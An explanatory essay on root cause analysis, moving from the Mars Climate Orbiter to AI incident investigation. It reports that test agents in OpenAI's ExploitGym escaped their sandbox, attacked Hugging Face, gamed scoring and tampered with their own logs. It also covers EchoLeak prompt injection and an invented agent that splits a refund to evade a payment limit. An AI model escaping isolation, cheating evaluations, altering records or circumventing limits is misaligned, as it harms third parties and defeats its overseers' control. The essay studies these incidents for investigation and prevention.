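# Root cause analysis in complex systems: when a system's design and its deployers' assumptions differ

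## What root cause analysis is and how design and use come apart

Root cause analysis means working back from a failure to the conditions that produced it, so that people can change them. Engineers, manufacturers, hospitals and software companies use it. According to *Root Cause Analysis*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, the aim is to prevent the failure from recurring, which takes more than getting the system running again. A root cause is a condition that helped produce the failure and whose removal would prevent that failure or similar ones. A failure usually has more than one. A contributing factor made the failure more likely or worse but was not enough to cause it on its own.

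Sometimes investigators find a broken part. Cases are harder when the system worked as designed but the people who deployed it expected something else. The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft in 1999 had elements of both.

NASA launched the orbiter in December 1998 to study Martian weather and relay signals for a lander that would follow. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the craft and operated it day to day from Denver. Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in California that managed the mission, worked out its path. The craft controlled its orientation with flywheels, which slowly built up momentum that it shed by firing small thrusters. Each firing also pushed the craft slightly off course. Ground software calculated the size of the push and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used in their model of the trajectory.

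The interface specification for that file required impulse (force multiplied by time) in newton-seconds. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the ground software wrote it in pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated every push in the file by that factor. For example, it treated a push of 10 pound-force seconds, which is 44.5 newton-seconds, as 10 newton-seconds.

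The small errors added up over the nine-month flight. The navigators had aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. About an hour before the craft fired its engine to enter orbit, they calculated that it could pass as low as 110 kilometres, still above the 80 they thought it could survive. A later reconstruction with the corrected numbers gave 57 kilometres. On 23 September 1999, the orbiter's signal disappeared behind the planet 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and controllers never regained contact.

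An investigator here has to compare what the specification required, what the engineers built, and what the users assumed. The navigators assumed the units that the specification required, but the software used different ones, which makes the error an ordinary defect. The Los Angeles Times' *String of Missteps Doomed Orbiter; JPL Found at Fault* reports that Noel Hinners, a Lockheed Martin vice president, said the company's engineers had forgotten to check the specification. "It was overlooked", he told reporters.

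A second, less famous discrepancy was that the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The orbiter's solar array was lopsided, so sunlight pushed on the craft unevenly and the flywheels built up momentum quickly. The mission's engineers had planned to turn the craft over once a day to cancel the effect, but they later dropped the plan as unnecessary, and nobody told the navigation team. The navigators assumed that the orbiter closely resembled Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier craft with symmetrical arrays. The array and thrusters worked as designed, but the units error applied to every extra firing, so the false assumption made the defect far more damaging.

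A system's designed function is what its makers specified and built it to do under stated conditions. Its operating conditions are the environments, inputs, durations and users for which they intended it to perform that function. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or places it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it under its own authority (the EU's AI Act has its own legal definitions of both). A deployer assumption is anything the deployer takes for granted about the system's function, limits or surroundings, written down or not. A mismatch is a difference between a deployer assumption and the system's designed function or operating conditions.

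Lockheed Martin was mostly the orbiter's provider and JPL its deployer, though the roles overlapped, since JPL also managed the development and Lockheed Martin also helped fly the craft. The deployer's assumption that the orbiter behaved like Mars Global Surveyor produced a mismatch with the design. The use of pound-force seconds was a fault in the product.

### One root cause or several

NASA's mishap board for the Mars Climate Orbiter named one root cause, the failure to use metric units in the ground software, and eight contributing causes. The contributing causes included the navigators' unfamiliarity with the spacecraft, a navigation team that was too small, poor training, weak checking of the ground software, and the team's failure to make a fifth course correction that it discussed at the last moment.

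The board found only one root cause largely because of the definition it used. The draft NASA rule it followed defined a root cause as "the first causal action or failure to act" in a chain of events that better policy, or better adherence to it, could have controlled, so each chain could have only one. The rule classed anything that led to the root cause as a contributing cause. The programmers' inadequate training therefore ranked below their slip, even though it came first and helped cause the slip.

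The board still had a decent reason to single out the units error. Mars Polar Lander was due to land on 3 December 1999, and NASA had told the board to report by 5 November anything that could help it land safely. The units error was specific and certain, and the lander's team could check for it at once. It also passes the counterfactual test, which a suspected cause passes if the failure would not have happened without it. With the right numbers in the file, the navigators would very probably have seen the true path in time to correct it.

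But other causes pass the test about as well. A fifth correction could have raised the craft to a safe altitude regardless of the units in the file, if it had been prepared in advance and flown. The orbiter's computer correctly calculated the effect of each firing in metric units and sent the results to Earth. The navigators did not learn this until long after launch, and the board thought that an early comparison with the tracking data might have exposed the error. The navigators had noticed something wrong in April 1999, within about a week of starting to use the files, but they pursued it by e-mail instead of filing a formal anomaly report. Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, said from the start that "the problem here was not the error" and blamed the checks that had failed to detect it (CNN, 1999).

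The board also looked beyond a single root cause in its second report. NASA (2000) described the development team's inexperience as a key factor in the units mistake, and said the Mars programme had accepted significant cuts in money and staff while widening the scope of its operations. Naming one root cause was defensible as an urgent instruction to the lander's team, but it did not fully explain why NASA lost the orbiter.

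NASA later changed the definition. In version B of its mishap rule, since superseded, NASA (2017) reserves the term root cause for organisational factors, such as budgets, training, policies and management decisions, and expects several of them in a typical mishap. A contributing factor is one whose removal alone would not have prevented the outcome. Under these definitions, the units slip becomes an intermediate cause and the training and software checks behind it become possible root causes, although the evidence about the orbiter is the same.

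The newer approach also has a weakness, which is that an investigation can name organisational causes before anyone has explained the physical failure. This happened with Starliner, the Boeing capsule that lost several thrusters as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) lists three root causes: NASA supervised Boeing too loosely, Boeing's propulsion design let hardware run outside its qualification limits, and NASA's wish to keep two crew transport providers influenced its judgement of risk. The second is a clear case of actual use exceeding the operating conditions that hardware was qualified for. But engineers were still looking for the direct technical causes of the thruster failures when NASA published these findings (NASASpaceflight, 2026). Until those causes are known, it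 is hard to show that loose supervision led to the failures or that tighter supervision would have prevented them.

### Four ideas of what an accident is

When a part departs from its specification, the investigator can ask why, and the owner can repair or replace it. But an accident can also happen when every part meets its specification, and then replacing the parts won't stop it from happening again. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Unsafe at any AUC*, which applies the study of disasters to AI. Engineers use verification to check that they built the system to its specification, and validation to check that it is the right system to build. Both rely on assumed conditions of use, and neither generally captures how the parts will behave together in the real world.

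The distinction matters in practice because it affects whether investigators examine a component or ask people what they believed about it. It is partly a matter of how people classify the fault, since after any accident someone can declare the specification incomplete and call that the faulty part. Whether investigators start with the component or with people's beliefs depends a good deal on which of four common ideas of an accident they hold.

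The simplest model of an accident is a chain of events, in which each event causes the next and removing any one of them would have prevented the outcome. *Learning From NASA Mishaps*, a set of training slides, depicts accidents this way. At each event, the investigator asks whether an earlier event led to it and whether some condition was present. The slides also describe the common mistake of stopping after identifying the failed part and the immediate cause. The method is easy to follow and check, but the investigator chooses how far back the chain goes. For the orbiter, the chain goes back from its entry into the atmosphere of Mars to a bad trajectory, and then to an engineer who did not look at the specification. The 1999 board used a chain-of-events definition of root cause and stopped at roughly that point.

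The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's safeguards, the technical and human measures meant to prevent a failure or limit its harm, as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. An investigator using this model asks why each safeguard did not work. For the orbiter, the answers include the apparent lack of an end-to-end test of the ground software, the lack of independent review of the navigation, the missing anomaly report and the failure to prepare for the fifth correction. Kroll and colleagues object that the model treats failures as random. This criticism fits the popular version of the model better than Reason's own, since he traced many of the holes to management decisions. But the concern is sound, because several safeguards can fail at once when they depend on the same condition, which engineers call a common-cause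 failure. The navigation team's small size and its isolation from the people who had built the craft contributed to most of the orbiter's gaps.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems are dangerous because of their structure. Their parts interact in ways that operators cannot foresee, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that they have so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow called accidents in such systems normal because the structure itself makes them possible. An investigator with this view looks for unexpected combinations, and the orbiter provides an example. Most of the thrust acted at right angles to the line of sight from Earth, and Doppler tracking measures motion only along that line, so the navigators could barely see the effect that the file was misstating. The orbiter also had little slack, because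 the automatic sequence for entering orbit left no time to send up and check another correction. Perrow's model explains inaction less well. Kroll and colleagues argue that in the famous disasters people knew of the hazards beforehand and did not act on them, and the orbiter partly supports this. During the approach to Mars, one of the three methods of calculation kept giving a path closer to the planet than the others, and the navigators never resolved the difference.

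The engineer Jens Rasmussen treated safety as a problem of control at every level, from legislators and managers down to the people at the machine. In his account, cost and workload pressures push everyone towards the limit of what is safe. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built a method of analysis on this idea. A controller, human or automatic, acts on a process model, which is its picture of the state of the thing it controls. Accidents follow when that picture is wrong and no feedback corrects it. The navigators believed they were steering something like Mars Global Surveyor. Velocity data that could have corrected their figures was arriving on Earth, but they did not know it existed. Of the four models, Leveson's is best suited to mismatches between a system's design and its users' assumptions, because it treats a false assumption as a cause to investigate in its own right. It also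 requires the most evidence, and records of what managers believed are usually less detailed than telemetry.

### The steps of an investigation

In its June 2000 rule for mishap investigations, NASA (2000) put the work in a sensible order. Investigators secure the evidence, collect witness statements as soon as possible, build a timeline from the last event of the mishap, choose their analytical tools, and only then determine causes. A failure that may involve a mismatch calls for some further steps:

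1. Preserve the evidence and decide who investigates. NASA's later rule requires that most members of an investigating board or team be independent of the operation that failed.
2. Build the timeline and trace causes back from the failure, with repeated questions and diagrams.
3. Work out who controlled what, what they believed about it and what feedback they had.
4. Compare the designed function and operating conditions with the deployer's assumptions, including those that nobody wrote down.
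5. Test each suspected cause. With an AI system this can mean a replay: investigators run the system again from a recorded point, unchanged or with one thing altered, and count how often the failure returns.
6. Establish what the provider and the deployer could each have done to prevent the failure.
7. Choose corrections, carry them out and check that they work.

Investigators seldom get through this list in one pass, because they return to the timeline whenever a suspected cause fails its test. Under NASA's approach, they keep tracing causes until they know the organisational factors or run out of data. How soon the data run out depends largely on what people saved in the first hours after the incident.

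## Preserving the evidence and deciding who investigates

After a failure, most people want the system working again quickly, but restoring it can destroy evidence. A restart clears the memory, a patch overwrites the faulty version, and routine deletion keeps removing old logs. Unless someone is still in danger, investigators should copy the evidence before anyone repairs the system. They should also record who made each copy and when, and calculate its cryptographic hash, a short string that would change if anyone later altered the file.

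Some of this evidence shows what the system did. For an AI system, it includes the exact versions of the model and software, the configuration, the prompts, the tools and permissions the system had, and logs of all inputs and outputs. Other evidence shows what people expected. Contracts and instructions for use record the designed function and operating conditions as the provider described them, while risk assessments and e-mails may record what the deployer assumed. The Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators pursued their first doubts by e-mail, so an investigator who saved only the formal anomaly reports would have missed them.

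The version of a document matters too, because a provider can rewrite its online instructions the day after an accident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that incident reports link to archived copies from the time of the incident.

Many assumptions are never written down, so investigators try to interview people within days of the incident. It helps to hold back the logs until interviewees have said what they expected the system to do, because people who know how things turned out tend to remember having had doubts.

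### Why AI evidence spoils quickly

An AI system involved in an incident may be gone within weeks, because providers update their models, sometimes under the same name. Even the provider can struggle to work out which change caused a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users excessively. The company suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. Ezell and colleagues discuss this case and recommend that developers keep a change log for every version, covering the training data, training methods and surrounding code.

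Logs can disappear as fast as models. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation needs them. They suggest longer initial periods for agents that do risky work, such as handling someone's money.

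Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files in 2% of runs. Ten reruns would all go well about 82% of the time, and an investigator could easily conclude that nothing was wrong. Saving the settings makes a rerun more faithful, but the agent's surroundings must match too. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer support agent that looks up each customer's order history and gives tailored advice, but gives only generic advice when a limit prevents the lookup. A later test without that limit would show nothing unusual. They therefore ask for a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it.

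Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. This text, which researchers call the chain of thought, is often the best available evidence of why an agent did something. But it does not always reflect the process that produced the action, so an investigator should log it as something the agent wrote and leave open whether it gives the real reason.

### Matching records to possible causes

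Deciding what to save is hard without some idea of what might have gone wrong. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an AI agent's failure into three kinds and list the records that would help to test each.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Records that help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the code that connects the model to its tools | System prompts, logs from the connecting code, system documentation, change logs |
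| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information the agent had or lacked | User prompts, outside material the agent read, tool versions, permissions, states and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Reasoning traces, responses and actions |

Reasoning traces, actions and timestamps are relevant to system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. To reconstruct an incident, investigators also need the settings and access to the same version of the model. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" for visible flaws in what an agent does, without implying that it thinks as a person does. They place these errors last in the causal chain, as results of the system and its context. The boundaries between categories are loose enough that a badly specified reward could count as a system factor or a contextual one, and they advise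 choosing whichever label points to a useful correction.

Their main example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An e-mail containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Missing filters were a system factor, and the malicious e-mail was a contextual one. But the public information isn't enough to identify the cognitive error. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden command from a user's request, or it may have identified the command as malicious and complied anyway. Better labelling of untrusted text might fix the first problem but do little for the second. Microsoft has since changed the product, but outsiders can't judge how well the change addresses the cause without the logs and reasoning traces.

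The framework is a good guide to what to save from the agent and its surroundings, but it is less helpful for evidence about the people in charge. Investigators need messages, minutes and interviews to find out why a manager let a risky test continue. A serious incident at OpenAI in 2026 showed how much can depend on this evidence.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, asks a model to turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out some safeguards that protect its public products and relied on isolation. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and was supposed to have no contact with the other agents.

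The isolation failed. Agents began using an internal server that supplied them with software packages as a message board. They reached the internet through that server, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, they downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

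Several of OpenAI's assumptions about isolation proved wrong. It had treated the lack of a direct internet connection as enough to keep agents offline, but a shared service gave them an indirect one. It had also expected agents in separate sandboxes to work separately, but it had given them shared credentials for the package server, and in May agents used those credentials to write notes there without exploiting any flaw. That part of the failure was a mismatch, because the server accepted files from authorised users as designed, while OpenAI had assumed agents would only fetch packages from it. The route to the internet did depend on flaws in the server, including some that nobody had known about, so the incident combined defects with false assumptions, as the loss of the orbiter had.

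Another assumption was that the repairs would keep agents off the internet. OpenAI discovered in early July that agents had taken control of the server. It rebuilt the server, blocked the paths they had used and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

### A timeline of what people saw and what they made of it

In a good timeline, each entry records what someone observed, when, and how the investigator knows. Interpretations go in a separate column, because they often change while the observations stay the same. The table below uses this format for the warnings OpenAI had before it connected its own agents with the break-in. The observations come mainly from OpenAI's report, and the interpretations are partly inferences from how its staff responded.

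| Date (2026) | Observation | Apparent interpretation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Unclear |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network; responders traced this to ExploitGym and found the message board | Not serious enough to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | The package server failed under heavy agent traffic; responders found unauthorised administrator-level changes | A security hole that staff could close |
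| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it; OpenAI got in touch as a customer | OpenAI might be a victim |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to files containing Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced after its break-in | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders knew that agents in this test were communicating through the server and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. According to OpenAI, when the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or what it meant. So the responders' knowledge apparently did not reach the people who approved the restart.

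OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It does not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. They may have lacked the authority to stop it, followed a rule that did not fit the case, or trusted the sandbox to hold, and each would need a different correction. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company's report contains no reasoning from its employees and almost no verbatim reasoning from its models. The objection is fair, because without the employees' account, readers can see that they missed a warning but can't tell why their decision seemed sensible to them.

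A second timeline is a useful check on the first. Wijk and colleagues built theirs from the agents' transcripts and messages. Both timelines show an agent finding exposed Hugging Face credentials at about 9.40 am on 10 July, but OpenAI counts 14 and Wijk and colleagues mention two. The difference may have a simple explanation, but until it is explained the entry should include both numbers. Wijk and colleagues also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, which the transcripts lacked, so the order of events that happened close together is less certain than it would look on a chart.

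The two reports differ more seriously about motive. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by stealing solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. In their written reasoning, the agents worried that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, and they went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents' process model was wrong, but it was not absurd. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that ExploitGym's public code includes such a check.

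The distinction affects the remedy. Guarding the answers more closely would help against agents trying to steal them, but would do little about agents that already have them and are trying to look honest. More generally, a harmful act does not prove a harmful motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that researchers investigating worrying behaviour by AI models have mostly found benign explanations. A benign explanation is unlikely for the Hugging Face agents, since many of them acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. Even so, the investigator should record that an agent copied a private file before arguing about why.

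### Records that agents had altered

The agents' fear of the scorer also damaged the evidence. In at least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, about 7%, an agent made the record show one command while the system ran another. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests of the technique. They looked for subtler alterations and found none, but could not rule them out. Some agents also tried to erase earlier parts of their records, apparently without success.

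OpenAI, however, states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors read a different log from the one OpenAI gave to the outside investigators. The company does not explain which log it means, which matters to anyone relying on the transcripts.

OpenAI did preserve some evidence well. When responders took the compromised package server offline on 5 July, they preserved its storage, including old messages that would otherwise have been lost because the replacement started without them. Evidence from outside OpenAI also helped. Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server, which supported the link between the two incidents without relying on any transcript.

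Later in July, OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This kept the model from doing further harm and preserved it as evidence, but neither the outside investigators nor, by the company's account, its own researchers could run it. Plane crash investigators face a similar choice when testing a part would destroy it, but here the obstacle was a policy that OpenAI could relax under supervision.

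### What each inquiry could examine

OpenAI investigated itself first. In July it promised a review with external advisers. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), it also promised oversight from its Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the foundation that controls the company. The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike helped check key findings. OpenAI had everything it needed to examine all three kinds of cause in Ezell and colleagues' framework, including the records of how it trained the models.

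OpenAI's most useful findings concern the system and the context. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings to get round an obstacle, and this behaviour became more common over a training run that helped produce the research model. The tasks made matters worse. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. These are plausible causes, but outsiders have to take the training results largely on trust. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company left out the exact prompt it had given the agents, one of the first things an investigator would want to see.

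The outside inquiry was smaller. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment for the assessment. OpenAI gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board.

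OpenAI set the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. That left out the first message boards in May and the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models were involved?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did their reasoning develop?
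5. Did they conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did ExploitGym itself contribute?

The terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's planned corrections would help. The outsiders could therefore establish much about what happened and what the agents wrote about it, but they could not investigate most of the possible root causes.

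The investigators were careful about the evidence they did get. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which would make the agents look more uniformly intent on attacking. For the third visit, it added 1,196 transcripts chosen only because the agents had used the message board. Some of these were also in the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each. From this they estimated that agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

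The investigators still had so much to read that they had to rely on AI for most of it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack, and spent roughly $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI on it. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have. It would have been sensible to check the key passages with another company's model, though that model might have shared some of the same weaknesses.

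### How independent the inquiry was

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report, except a description of the inquiry's general scope and terms. The investigators could say whether they thought OpenAI had removed anything important, and they wrote that it had not, except where they noted otherwise. One passage it removed described how the research model had been trained and used, which relates to the system factors that the inquiry was not allowed to study.

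LessWrong readers quickly criticized *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. They argued that the team was too small, the date range too narrow and the list of questions too short, and that the investigators could not run the model responsible for about 95% of the agents in the attack. One wrote that the report "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. The same reader asked for "NTSB-level access", referring to the US board that investigates air accidents.

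The investigators acknowledged most of these limits but thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent". They valued being brought in early, while OpenAI was still investigating, and getting unredacted transcripts. Platformer adds that the law did not require OpenAI to publish this much detail.

The report was partly independent, despite the charge that it was not independent in any sense. It contradicts OpenAI's account of what the agents were trying to do and includes awkward facts about altered records, and the company let both stand. But its critics are right on the point that matters most for root cause analysis, which is that investigators who can't choose the questions can report honestly on everything they see and still never reach the cause. The inquiry set a good precedent for early access to evidence, but it was much too narrow to be a model for finding out why an AI company's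 safeguards failed.

METR had asked for more in a proposal for investigating such incidents, which it published on 28 July 2026, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, independent researchers would lead the inquiries into the most serious cases, or at least review them in depth. They would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's corrections would deal with the cause. To do this, they would need to run every model involved, interview staff, see complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough inquiries, developers would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed.

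METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could publish the basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI were an inquiry of this narrower kind. The proposal also applies to more than one company, because METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several developers acted against their users' intentions, and Anthropic had reported escapes from its own test environments.

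### What an air accident board can do

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) decides for itself what to examine. The law lets its investigators enter an accident site, inspect any related record or facility, and test any part of the aircraft, and the board can subpoena documents and witnesses. The airline and the manufacturer usually take part because few others know the aircraft as well. Both can propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis and neither company can veto it. Some material stays confidential, such as cockpit sound recordings. The law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to resist its conclusions.

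Wijk and colleagues had none of these powers. They could request data and interviews, but OpenAI could decline. A board for AI incidents would not need the company's consent, and it could have asked the on-call staff why they let the test continue on 27 June. It would still rely heavily on the company's engineers, probably more than the NTSB does, because an outside laboratory can test a turbine blade far more easily than it can repeat the training of a frontier model. The NTSB can also only recommend corrections, and regulators and companies decide whether to make them.

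Air accident investigators also have the flight data recorder, which regulators require airliners to carry. Its case is built to survive a crash, and pilots cannot rewrite the data it has stored. The agents at OpenAI, however, could tamper with part of the system that recorded their actions. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of what they had done.

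## Tracing causes with repeated questions, cause graphs and fault trees

A timeline shows the order of events, but investigators still have to work out which ones caused the failure. Three ways of doing this are easier to compare using an invented case, because its facts aren't in dispute.

An online shop uses an AI agent from an outside provider to handle complaints. The shop's policy is to refund at most £50 when a customer returns something more than 30 days after delivery. The shop has two safeguards. The provider's payment tool rejects any payment over £50 on a late return, and an employee reviews the agent's payments every morning before the bank releases them.

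A customer asks to return a £240 coat after 45 days. The agent tries to refund the full price, and the tool rejects the payment. The agent then sends five payments of £48, and the tool accepts them all. The next morning the reviewer approves them too, since each is under £50 and she sees them among 300 others.

No part of this system was broken. The tool's spending limit applies to each payment, as the provider's instructions explain. The tool also has an optional limit on each order's total, but the shop left that off because it assumed that every refund would be a single payment. The shop made the same assumption when it gave the reviewer a list without order totals.

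### Five whys

The simplest method is to ask why the failure happened, then ask why about each answer, for about five rounds. It comes from Toyota, where Taiichi Ohno taught that repeating the question makes the problem and its solution clear. Suppose two careful analysts, Anna and Ben, try it on the refund.

| Question | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the customer get £240? | The agent split the refund into five payments | The reviewer approved five payments on one order |
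| Why? | The tool had rejected a single payment, so the agent looked for another way to settle the complaint | Her list had no order totals |
| Why? | Its instructions told it to settle complaints without involving staff | The shop had designed the list for human support staff, who paid each refund in one go |
| Why? | Managers judge the support department by how few complaints reach staff | Nobody redesigned the list when the agent took over |
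| Why? | The shop bought the agent to cut staff costs | The shop treated the agent as a new employee and not as a change to its payment system |

All ten answers are true. Anna would change how managers judge the support department, while Ben would make the shop review its financial controls whenever software takes over a job. Neither asked why the tool accepted the payments, so neither found out that the order limit was off.

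Card (2016), in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, traces several chains of causes for a hospital error in which a patient gets medicine meant for someone else. One chain goes from a missing wristband to a jammed label printer and ends at poor product design. Another covers nearly the same events but ends at the hospital's view that printers have nothing to do with safety. A third starts with two patients with similar names in one room, passes through a norovirus outbreak among the nurses, and ends at a culture of "just get the job done". A full diagram of the causes has 30 pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors. A single chain ending in one root cause would therefore identify less than 3% of the things the hospital could try to fix.

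Card also objects that the method treats the last answer as the best thing to fix. In the hospital, a barcode scanner that blocks the medicine until someone has checked the wristband would probably prevent more errors than a better printer. In the shop, someone could switch on the order limit in minutes, but the owners are unlikely to stop caring about staff costs.

The method's defenders make fairly modest claims for it. Card mentions Mark Graban, who writes about Toyota's methods and regards the five questions as one part of a much fuller process, and Olivier Serrat, who says people should ask as many questions as they need. Even Toyota's Teruyuki Minoura worried that users would reason from their desks instead of going to look. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) recommends the technique only for a very superficial review of a simple problem,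 not as a key technique for investigating a patient safety incident in a complex system.

Card would abandon repeated "why" questions for investigations but keep them for teaching. A favourite classroom example misreports a case at the Lincoln Memorial, where water was doing the damage and pigeons were not a problem. In the classroom version, the Washington Monument was wearing away because cleaners used harsh chemicals on pigeon droppings. The pigeons came for the spiders, the spiders for the midges, and the midges for the lights, so the answer was to switch the lights on an hour later. At the real memorial, the later lighting did reduce the midges by about 85%, but tourists complained that they couldn't get their photographs, and the lights went back to the old schedule. Card thinks students should also hear how the change turned out.

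Asking "why" repeatedly can produce more than one chain of causes. Anna and Ben could put their answers side by side and add a third chain about the tool. They would then be drawing a graph, and they would need a rule for deciding what belongs in it.

### Why-because graphs

Why-because analysis, developed by Peter Ladkin and his colleagues at Bielefeld University in Germany, provides such a rule. The analyst puts each event or condition in a graph and draws an arrow from every cause to its effect. Sanders sets out two tests in *Why-Because Analysis*. Under the counterfactual test, the analyst removes an arrow if the effect could have happened without the cause. Under the causal sufficiency test, the effect must have been bound to happen once all its causes in the graph were present. If it was not, something is missing. Analysts can test a large graph one small piece at a time, because the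 whole graph passes if every piece does.

The refund graph looks like this when written out as a table:

| Effect | Causes that pass the counterfactual test | Are they enough together? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer received £240 | The agent sent five payments; the tool accepted them; the reviewer approved them | Yes |
| The agent sent five payments | The customer asked for a full refund; the tool rejected a single payment of £240; the agent's instructions told it to settle complaints without staff | No |
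| The tool accepted the payments | Each payment was under £50; the order limit was off | Yes |
| The reviewer approved the payments | The tool had accepted them; her list had no order totals; she had 300 payments to check | Very nearly |
| The order limit was off | It is off by default; the shop assumed that every refund would be one payment | Yes |
| The list had no order totals | The shop had designed it for human staff; the shop assumed that every refund would be one payment | Yes |

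The shop's assumption appears twice. In a graph, it would be a single point with an arrow to each of the two safeguards. Neither Anna nor Ben could have seen from one chain that the assumption affected both.

The tool's rejection of the £240 payment also helped cause the split payments, even though this safeguard was working properly. Without the rejection, the agent would have sent one large payment, and the reviewer would probably have stopped it. This is a good reason to ask what the agent does after a rejection, but not a reason to remove the limit.

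The second row fails the sufficiency test because the agent might have apologised and offered £50 instead. Perhaps a cause is missing, such as instructions that never mentioned the refund policy. But the agent might act differently on another run, so even a complete list of causes might only make the split payments likely. The investigator then has to estimate how likely they were, and can use replay to do so.

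The counterfactual test is also known to miss causes that overlap. Suppose the provider's own standing instructions also told the agent to avoid involving staff. Deleting only the shop's instruction or only the provider's would change nothing, so both would fail the test even though together they made the difference. Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe the usual fix, which is to test one cause while supposing that the other is absent. Investigators of AI systems will probably need it, since providers and deployers often give an agent overlapping instructions.

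A method with explicit tests should lead different analysts to similar answers. Ladkin (2005), in *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs*, examined this by comparing two beginners' graphs of an American bombing in Afghanistan. A soldier had changed the battery in a GPS receiver, which then displayed its own position, as its makers had programmed it to. He passed those coordinates to a bomber as the target, and the bomb killed three American soldiers and five of their Afghan allies.

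The graphs had 18 and 19 points, and 12 points were clearly the same in both. After Ladkin standardised the wording, corrected some mistakes and cut the points that only one beginner had thought worth including, the graphs were almost identical. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because Ladkin compared only two graphs and edited both himself. The points he cut also included the failures to check the coordinates, which an investigator might well want to fix.

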